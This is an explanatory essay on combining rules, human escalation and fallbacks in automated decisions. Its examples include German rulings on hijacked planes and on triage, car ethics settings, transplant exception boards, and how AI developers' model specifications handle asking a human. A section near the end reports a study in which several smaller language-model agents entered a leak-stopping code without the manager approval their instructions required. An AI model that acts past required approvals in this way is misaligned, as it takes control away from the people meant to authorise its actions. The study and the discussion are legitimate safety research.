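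The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void, partly because parliament had no power to pass it. The constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief. It also required the whole federal government to decide whether to deploy them in an emergency affecting several states. Under the act, a single minister would usually have decided because the cabinet could rarely meet in time, but the judges did not accept urgency as a justification. Anyone designing an escalation procedure therefore can't simply refer a case to whoever can answer fastest, because the law may require someone slower to decide.

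The Federal Constitutional Court's better-known reason is human dignity. It reasoned that the passengers and crew can't escape or influence what happens to them, so the state treats them as mere objects of a rescue operation if it kills them to save people on the ground. The court found no such objection to shooting down an unmanned plane, or one carrying only the attackers, who are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up.

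The judges also doubted that a minister could know enough to make the decision. An association of pilots told them that fighter pilots can learn little about what is happening inside another aircraft, so assessments of the hijackers' aims usually remain speculative until the end. A cabin crew union said that communication between the cabin, the cockpit and the ground is error-prone, and that the situation on board can change within seconds. The law therefore escalated the decision to someone who would have been acting largely on suspicion.

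The Federal Constitutional Court rejected all of the government's several possible defences. It called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". It rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and because nobody could be sure they were doomed. Nor did the state's duty to protect the people on the ground justify shooting the plane down, since the state may fulfil this duty only by constitutional means.

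### Does the judgment apply to cars?

Most of the reasoning about the armed forces does not apply to cars, but the reasoning about dignity might. The Ethics Commission relied on it when it rejected sacrificing innocent people. Kirchmair thinks the comparison is misleading because a swerve only creates a probability of death and road users all face similar risks. He adds that regulating traffic is quite different from giving in to the logic of terrorists.

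These differences are real, but the Aviation Security Act, like a car's program, was written before anyone knew who might be killed. Parliament could have argued that the power to shoot down a plane made most citizens slightly safer. The Federal Constitutional Court nonetheless looked at the people trapped on board when the minister gives the order. If judges looked at the lone pedestrian when the car turns towards her, the argument from ignorance would fail. It can succeed only if they look at the moment when engineers write the program. Much of the dispute about cars is about which moment counts.

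The judges also thought uncertainty made the statute worse, because the minister might kill people unnecessarily, whereas Kirchmair thinks it makes the swerve easier to accept, because the pedestrian might survive. A car has both kinds of uncertainty. Its estimate of whether it can still brake in time may be wrong, and it can't predict exactly how badly it will injure someone, so the judges' worry applies to it as well.

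The judgment is also hard to reconcile with the Ethics Commission's suggestion that a car should cause the fewest deaths among people already in imminent danger. The passengers on the hijacked plane were already in such danger, and shooting it down would have reduced the number of deaths, yet the court did not allow the state to do it.

The judges ruled only on what parliament may authorise beforehand, not on whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. A court might therefore excuse a person for a decision that no German statute could have authorised.

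### Who gets the last intensive-care bed?

Triage is the choice of whom to treat when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. In June 2020, according to Human Rights Watch (2022), nine people with disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that Germany had no law on triage for Covid-19 patients. They feared that doctors would treat other patients instead of them.

The judges agreed in an order of 16 December 2021. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021) explains that the constitution forbids disadvantaging people because of a disability. Parliament usually has considerable freedom in how it protects them, but it has a specific duty to act when their lives are at stake and they cannot protect themselves. Parliament had not taken effective measures to protect them in triage.

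A professional association had given doctors detailed recommendations for intensive care, which explicitly ruled out giving priority on the basis of disability. The Federal Constitutional Court did not consider them sufficient protection for the people at risk. They weren't legally binding, and they treated frailty and other serious illnesses as signs of poor prospects, so a doctor might wrongly assume that a disabled patient had a bad prognosis. They also did not make clear that only the chance of surviving the present illness should count, not how long the patient might live afterwards.

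Under the order, parliament could lay down criteria, require several people to take part in each decision, or improve staff training. The Federal Constitutional Court repeated that dignity "prohibits any weighing of life against life", but held that parliament may still define criteria for distributing scarce treatment. The attending doctors had to remain responsible for each patient's medical assessment.

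Parliament responded with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises the rules, which applied only to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease:

- Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and not disability, age or frailty as such.
- They could not take a bed away from one patient to give it to another.
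- As a rule, two doctors with at least two years of experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.

The statute thus limited the reasons that could be used and left the judgement about each patient to people at the bedside. The law gazette dates the amending act 8 December 2022, but the Library of Congress says lawmakers added the section on 14 December, which may be the day it took effect. This was two and a half years after the complaint.

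Doctors then challenged the statute in court, arguing that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their profession. Two of the complainants were emergency and intensive-care doctors from Bremerhaven, according to *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), a statement by the local medical chamber, the Ärztekammer Bremen, which welcomed the result.

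The doctors won in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), an entry in the law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), records that section 5c violated the constitution's guarantee of occupational freedom and was void. The Library of Congress reports that the doctors' argument about conscience failed because they had described their work in general rather than specific treatment decisions. Their argument about their profession succeeded because choosing a treatment is part of a doctor's occupational freedom, which only a valid law can restrict. Section 5c was invalid because the constitution gives the power to regulate triage to the sixteen federal states. The local news site osna.fm reports that the judges saw the rules as dealing with the consequences of a pandemic rather than containing a disease. Two of the eight judges dissented.

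So the judges never decided whether the rules themselves were acceptable. The federal and state disability commissioners stress this and call on the states to agree quickly on uniform protection (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen, *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, fears that a patient's protection will depend on where she lives (*Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal*, 2025).

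The duty from 2021 remains. The Library of Congress describes two ways to fulfil it. Each state could pass its own rules, or the federal parliament could try to protect patients through the law on contracts between doctors and patients, an option it explicitly rejected in 2022.

The doctors won because the wrong parliament had made the rules. A state could still pass nearly the same ones, so the case does not give doctors a general right to decide without rules. A statute on care robots might have the same weakness if it told nurses how to treat patients, so its drafters should find out which parliament is responsible before they argue about the number of reminders.

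### Must parliament decide, or may the owner?

Kirchmair derives his demand for a law on crash dilemmas from the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights. This duty does not require a state to ban road traffic just because it is dangerous, but the state must regulate the particular dangers it knows about, for instance with a blood alcohol limit. In his view, the same duty requires the state to allow self-driving cars if they make the roads much safer.

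The triage order lends some support to Kirchmair's demand for a law, because it shows that German judges will order parliament to act when lives depend on other people's decisions. But the judges ordered parliament to prevent discrimination against disabled people, and the act on self-driving cars already forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. A lone pedestrian who complained that the act doesn't address group size would have a weaker case. Even if she won, parliament could probably choose among several answers. Kirchmair concludes that the Convention arguably neither requires nor forbids a program that saves the larger group. The duty to legislate, if it exists, therefore requires parliament to decide but leaves the content of the decision open.

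Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor would leave the decision to the person in the car. The "ethical knob" they proposed in 2017 would let her choose how much her own life should count against the lives of others, from egoism through impartiality to altruism. This takes the choice away from the company and respects her wish to govern her own life, which the Ethics Commission also valued. But it relies on her consent alone, although pedestrians are also at risk.

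Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller raised another problem in the same year, in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*. They argue that personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone acts in their own interest and all end up worse off. Suppose that with impartial cars everyone's yearly risk of dying in traffic is 10 in a million. An owner who chooses the egoistic setting lowers her own risk by 1 in a million but adds 3 in a million in total to other people's risks, spread across so many people that nobody notices.

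If a car owner chooses an egoistic setting while the others stay impartial, her risk is 9 instead of 10. If the others have all chosen egoistic settings, it is 12 instead of 13. Every owner is better off with the egoistic setting whatever the others do, so they all choose it and end up with a risk of 12. A mandatory impartial setting would bring them back to 10. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever an egoistic setting adds more risk for other people than it removes for the owner. People without a car have even more reason to want the mandatory setting, because they would otherwise face a risk of 13.

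This is a good argument against the egoistic settings of the knob. It doesn't apply to an owner who wants her car to go over the cliff rather than hit the children on the hillside road, because that setting makes other people safer. The wording of the German decree also seems to allow this, since it only forbids ranking people outside the car below its occupants. But she can make that choice only for herself, so the car should not follow the setting when her own children are in the back.

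Himmelreich suggests that passengers could set some aspects of how their car drives, as long as the balance between mobility and safety lets everyone fairly pursue their own interests. For example, a passenger might choose to arrive later and brake more gently, but not to pass cyclists more closely. Similarly, Mrs Brandt could tell her robot to remind her three times instead of once, but not to bring her the last dose when Mr Keller needs it too.

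## How can rules and escalation be combined?

The robot can follow the regulator's rule on refused pills where it fits and call the nurse where it doesn't, and the regulator can use the nurses' decisions to improve the rule. This arrangement needs a policy for foreseen cases, a trigger for escalating the rest, a fallback until someone answers, and a procedure for turning decided cases into new rules. Without that procedure, nurses would have to keep answering the same question about yellow pills. Waymo did something similar when it changed the instruction for its whole fleet after the San Francisco power cut.

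Different people should approve the different parts:

| Part | In the care home | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Accept a second refusal and record it | The regulator, under powers from parliament |
| Trigger | Call the nurse if the pill looks different from last time | The regulator sets a minimum, and a home may add to it |
| Fallback | Keep the pill at hand and call again at noon | The regulator, on medical advice |
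| Single decision | Skip today's dose | Mrs Brandt if she is able to decide, otherwise a nurse or doctor |
| New rule | Tell residents when a pill has changed colour | A committee for details, the regulator if it changes which duty comes first |

A care home short of nurses has a reason to make its robots call them rarely, so it shouldn't decide alone when the robots must call. The fallback needs the same authority as the rule, because it determines what a robot does when nobody answers.

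### Who gets a liver in the United States

American hospitals have long used an arrangement like this for donated livers. A formula turns clinical data into a score called MELD, which ranks patients aged 12 and over by medical urgency. The score is inaccurate for some of them. A patient with liver cancer, for example, may have a low score because her liver still works fairly well. Her hospital can then request an exception, which gives her a different score.

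The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the system, has written rules for many exceptions too. According to UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), an article from a Pittsburgh hospital group, a patient with any of nine diagnoses gets an exception automatically if she meets fixed clinical criteria. Other requests go to people:

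1. The request goes to one of the National Liver Review Board's three specialist boards, which OPTN (2020) lists as adult liver cancer, other adult diagnoses, and children.
2. Reviewers have seven days to vote. On the eighth day, a case without a vote goes to another reviewer chosen at random, under OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2019).
3. If the board refuses, the hospital can appeal, but the patient can't. In the 2020 edition of OPTN's guidelines, the same five reviewers look at the case again, and four of them have to agree. After that, the hospital can turn to an appeals team and finally to the national liver committee.
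4. The hospital has to renew an exception every 90 days.

If the reviewers don't decide within 21 days, the patient gets the exception she asked for. This fallback favours her over everyone she overtakes on the list.

Schumacher (2025), in *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report*, gives figures for June 2022 to June 2024:

| | First requests | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
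| All requests | 10,126 | 10,806 |
| Approved automatically | 3,058 (30%) | 9,085 (84%) |
| Sent to a board | 7,005 | 1,717 |
| Denied | 1,628 | 119 |
| Score assigned because time ran out | 4 | 1 |

The automatic rules decide most of the routine renewals without reviewers. Only five of nearly 21,000 requests ended in the fallback, so whom the fallback favours makes little difference here. Reviewers denied 14.5% of the first requests that reached the adult cancer board and 44.1% of those that reached the board for other adult diagnoses. Most patients never need the exception process, since 83% of those who received a liver had no exception.

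OPTN has also changed the rules in response to cases. The national board replaced regional boards, which had differed in how they awarded exceptions. OPTN (2017) wanted the liver committee to be able to write national guidance on common requests. After the national board's first six months, OPTN proposed automatically approving more exception requests for liver cancer.

It is harder to tell whether the computer approves the right requests. UPMC reports a study of 4,179 liver cancer requests that went to reviewers. Patients whose requests were denied had nearly three times as much of a protein that can indicate an aggressive tumour. Scott Biggins, who took part in the study and chairs OPTN's liver committee, concludes that automation hasn't gone too far. The study suggests that the reviewers are paying attention, but it leaves out the requests the computer approved, so it can't show whether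 any of those should have gone to a reviewer.

Guidance can also be too narrow. *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* (Harris, Bearl and Wright, 2025) examined 591 exception requests for children waiting for a heart. Only 55% followed the board's guidance. Reviewers approved 97% of those and 85% of the rest. Either the guidance leaves out many good reasons for an exception, or reviewers find it hard to refuse requests for children who need a heart.

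Reviewers look at status exceptions for adults who need a heart only after the exceptions take effect. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that over a quarter of the patients with such requests got a heart before the regional board received the paperwork. Boards later denied the requests of 115 people who had already received hearts ahead of more than seven thousand other potential recipients. A late review can improve the next decision, but it can't undo a transplant. If an action is irreversible and can be delayed, the fallback should be to wait for review.

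### Rules that only specialists may apply

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, divides its content rules partly by who may apply them. Software and ordinary reviewers apply most of them quickly. But some rules in its public Community Standards, such as those on veiled threats, require more information or context, and specialist teams apply them after somebody has escalated a post. For example, "See you after the match" may be friendly or menacing, and a reviewer who sees only the post can't tell which.

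The specialists can also make exceptions. With a "newsworthiness allowance", they leave up a post that breaks a rule because the public interest in it outweighs the risk of harm. Meta reported 68 of these between June 2021 and June 2022, including 13 for posts by politicians. Another exception covers posts that break the wording of a rule but not its purpose. In 2022, during Sri Lanka's economic crisis, a medical union there asked on Facebook for donated medicines, although Meta's rules prohibited requests for pharmaceutical drugs. Meta allowed the post and others like it. Its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of the company's decisions, agreed with the outcome but objected that Meta had not told the public about this kind of exception.

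Aristotle would have recognised this as equity. Meta also turned one decision into a rule by allowing similar posts. The weakness is in how cases get escalated. Every American transplant hospital knows how to request an exception, but an ordinary Facebook user has no reliable way to reach the specialists. Meta made only 68 allowances in a year on services with billions of users, so many people probably lost equally newsworthy posts because nobody with influence noticed them.

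### Letting the system learn from verdicts

Committees take months to turn cases into rules. A system could instead learn directly from each verdict. Dargasz (2025) tried this with a simulated delivery robot in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The robot learned to move through reinforcement learning, finding out by trial and error which actions earned rewards, but it learned its duties from a judge.

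The robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. If it bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the river. Others fall in from the shore, and nobody gets out unless the robot pulls them out. It starts without any moral rules and repeats the following steps:

1. It takes note of the morally relevant facts, such as a person in the water.
2. It finds the rules that apply to these facts and checks whether one action can satisfy them all.
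3. If the rules conflict, it follows the one with priority. If it has learned no priority, it picks one at random.
4. It acts. If the rule sets a goal, such as a rescue, a trained network chooses the moves. If the rule is a prohibition, the robot continues its delivery while a filter blocks forbidden moves.
5. If the judge disapproves, it names the duty that the robot neglected and the fact that gave rise to it.
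6. The robot adds this as a new rule, unless it already has it, and ranks it above the rules it had just followed.

Suppose somebody is drowning and another person is in the robot's way on the bridge. The robot has no priority yet between rescuing and not pushing, and it happens to follow the ban on pushing, so it holds back. The judge objects that it should have gone to the rescue because someone was in the water. From then on, the robot ranks rescuing above not pushing.

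After 100 rounds of feedback, Dargasz tested the robot in 1,000 more. It rescued someone from the water in all 631 rounds where this was needed, and it delivered every package. The two duties conflicted in 44 rounds, and the robot pushed someone off the bridge in each of those rounds and in no others. It had learned the judge's priority perfectly, whether or not that priority was a good one.

The judge was a program with fixed views, so the test doesn't show what happens when judges disagree, as nurses do. In the procedure as Dargasz states it, the robot adds rankings and never removes any, so two judges with opposite views would leave it with each rule ranked above the other. The robot and its judge also differed on what a duty required. The judge treated stepping onto an occupied bridge as a breach, while the robot had learned only to avoid pushing people. A human who approves a rule in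 words would still have to check how the robot carries it out.

Dargasz's robot doesn't escalate, because it receives a verdict only after it has acted. But a designer could replace the random choice in the third step with a call to a human. The robot would then ask whenever two of its rules conflicted and no earlier verdict had ranked them, so it would ask less often as it learned.

A successor to this design leaves that choice to the machine. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, use one module to handle moral rules, a second to pursue the task, and a third to block forbidden actions. A person or an expert committee supplies the moral verdicts. In their example, a therapy chatbot protects its patients' private data, so it doesn't tell anyone when a patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The overseer objects,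 and the chatbot learns that reporting such a danger comes before privacy. Then a patient sends the same message and asks the chatbot not to intervene. The chatbot also has a rule about following patients' wishes, and no verdict has ranked this rule against reporting danger. The task module therefore decides, perhaps by estimating how real the danger is. This seems to be the kind of case that should go to a human, if one can answer quickly enough. Jahn and colleagues have not yet tested the full system with human overseers.

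Particularists would point out that a robot learning from a single verdict may generalize it too far. If the nurse lets Mrs Brandt skip a dose because it makes her dizzy, the robot might conclude that dizziness is always a reason to skip a pill. But Mr Keller may be dizzy because he missed yesterday's pill. It would be safer to apply the verdict only to Mrs Brandt until a committee has seen enough similar cases to decide how widely it applies.

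### Negotiating while the system runs

Some conflicts don't need a verdict, because the law allows several answers and the people concerned might agree on one. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing systems to reach such agreements by negotiating people's preferences at runtime. The law and safety rules would impose limits, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls *hard ethics*, and the systems would negotiate only the choices that remain within them, which he calls *soft ethics*.

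Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules are fixed, but within them the drone has to balance the quality of its data against its battery, the disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people nearby. The right balance may depend on the season, the place or a local event, so a designer who fixed it in advance would often get it wrong. They want designers to write *meta-requirements* instead, which specify how the drone learns what people prefer, detects conflicts, takes new feedback into account and stays within the law.

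Suppose the drone may fly no lower than 50 metres. A conservation agency wants it at 60 metres to get sharp pictures, and villagers want it no lower than 120 metres over their gardens. The drone can propose 60 metres over the marsh and 120 over the village, which may satisfy everyone. But if the rarest birds nest in the gardens, somebody has to give way. The designers then need either a human to decide or a fallback, so negotiation doesn't replace the other parts of a combined arrangement.

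Whoever designs the negotiation also has a lot of power, because she chooses who takes part. Birds can't take part, and some villagers will never have heard of the drone. Autili and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it open, along with how to ensure that negotiations end in agreement. They describe their paper as a basis for future work that offers no concrete solution, and they haven't run any trials. Negotiation seems promising for flight heights and pill reminders, but not for crashes.

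### How language models divide the work

A language model can encounter almost any kind of situation, so its developer can write exact rules for only a few. For the rest, OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 leave some decisions to the model and others to the people it works for.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
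|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Rules at the "root" level, which no developer or user can override | A short list of "hard constraints", such as never seriously helping anyone to build weapons of mass destruction |
| The model's judgement | Defaults that it adapts to the situation and to what users want | Nearly everything else, guided by values that Anthropic explains at length |
| Asking a person | When a request is unclear and a wrong guess would be costly, or when the limits agreed for a task require approval | Above all before a destructive or irreversible step |

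Anthropic's reasons for this division resemble Kaplow's. The company generally prefers judgement because rules fail in situations nobody anticipated, but it uses fixed rules where a mistake would be so serious that predictability matters more.

The hard constraints also can't conflict with each other. They only restrict what Claude itself does, so it can always satisfy all of them by declining to act. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction if two root-level rules conflict. Both companies thus chose inaction as the fallback at the highest level. This makes sense when acting could do terrible harm, but much less sense when the harm comes from waiting.

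A model that keeps stopping to ask questions wastes a lot of time on long tasks. Anthropic therefore suggests that Claude look for ways to ask a human while continuing with other work, or to make reversible choices. A care robot could message the nurse and go on to the next resident while the nurse reads the message.

In both documents, the model usually asks the user or the business that deployed it, and either may have an interest in the answer. For example, a user might ask an agent to cut costs at a factory, and the cheapest plan might send fumes towards a school. Asking the user for approval would leave out the people at the school.

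### When the system doesn't know that it should ask

All of these arrangements depend on somebody noticing that a case needs a human. A trigger based on a list, such as "call after a second refusal", catches only the cases on it. A trigger based on conflicts between rules works only if the system already has both rules. Before its first lesson, Dargasz's robot had no rule about rescue, so no conflict arose when it drove past drowning people. A third kind of trigger responds to the system's own uncertainty, but Mrs Brandt's robot is not uncertain when she clearly refuses a yellow pill twice. In the cost model for the care robot, missing such cases could cancel much of the benefit of combining rules with escalation.

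Language models might do better, since they can take in facts that nobody put on a list. But they would have to respond to the facts themselves, not to how someone describes them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), a study from September, tested this on nine models, most of which now have successors. Each model played an agent that had to act or hold back in three scripted situations.

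Of the three situations, the one closest to an escalation decision involves a chemical leak. An engineer asks the agent monitoring an industrial site to enter a code that would stop the leak. The agent's instructions forbid this without a manager's approval, and a legal review is still under way. The other two are about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and giving a customer details of a company's data policy.

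Libert and colleagues wrote each situation in five wordings with the same facts, and at five levels of seriousness. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a nature reserve and a school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model. In another 1,000 runs per situation, they added facts that settled the matter, such as the manager's permission. They then measured four things:

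- whether the wording changed the decision;
- whether decisions moved in one direction as the stakes rose;
- whether a model decided the same way each time;
- whether it chose the option that everyone involved wanted and had authorised, once there was one.

If *p* is the share of runs in which a model acts at a given level of seriousness, its score for deciding the same way each time is

1 − 4 × the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the five levels.

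A model scores 1 whether it always acts or always waits, and 0 if it acts half the time.

No model did well on all four measures in all three situations. For eight of the nine, changing only the wording shifted the rate of acting by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always acted on one wording and almost never on another. In the data-policy case, six models acted about half the time. Models generally responded sensibly to higher stakes, in that their rates of acting stayed level or moved in only one direction.

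Four models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for consistency on the chemical leak, so consistent behaviour is possible. But several of the smaller models scored high by going along with the engineer however serious the leak was, without the approval their instructions required. They also correctly handled the runs in which the matter was settled, so they could follow a clear decision from above. A regulator who wants a robot to wait for the nurse needs to test whether it waits, as well as whether it acts consistently.

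The study provides limited evidence about triggers. It used only three scripts, and only the leak is clearly a choice between acting and waiting for approval. The instructions also told the agent that approval was necessary, a hint that a model doesn't get when it has to notice an unforeseen case. Real work may therefore be harder, although designers can add fixed checks that these tests left out, such as a program that blocks the code until the manager approves it, regardless of the model's decision.

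A care-home regulator could use this method by giving the robot five descriptions of the same refusal and checking whether it calls the nurse each time. This would reveal an unreliable trigger for escalation, but not a case that no one had thought to test.

For those cases, it helps if people can escalate a decision as well as the system. A doctor who knows a liver patient can ask for an exception to the formula's ranking, so the formula doesn't have to detect its own mistakes. Mrs Brandt, her daughter and the cleaner should likewise be able to call the nurse about a decision the robot has made.

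Random checks can find what everybody missed. Suppose a regulator's 1,000 robots settle 900 refusals a week without calling anyone, and 1% of these rest on a misunderstanding about the colour of a pill. If nurses recheck 45 of the 900 each week, they look at 180 in four weeks, and the chance that at least one is a yellow-pill case is

1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 84%.

The figures are invented, but they suggest that a modest number of checks can find a common mistake within weeks. The nurses would have to talk to the residents, though, because the robot's log would show only two clear refusals.
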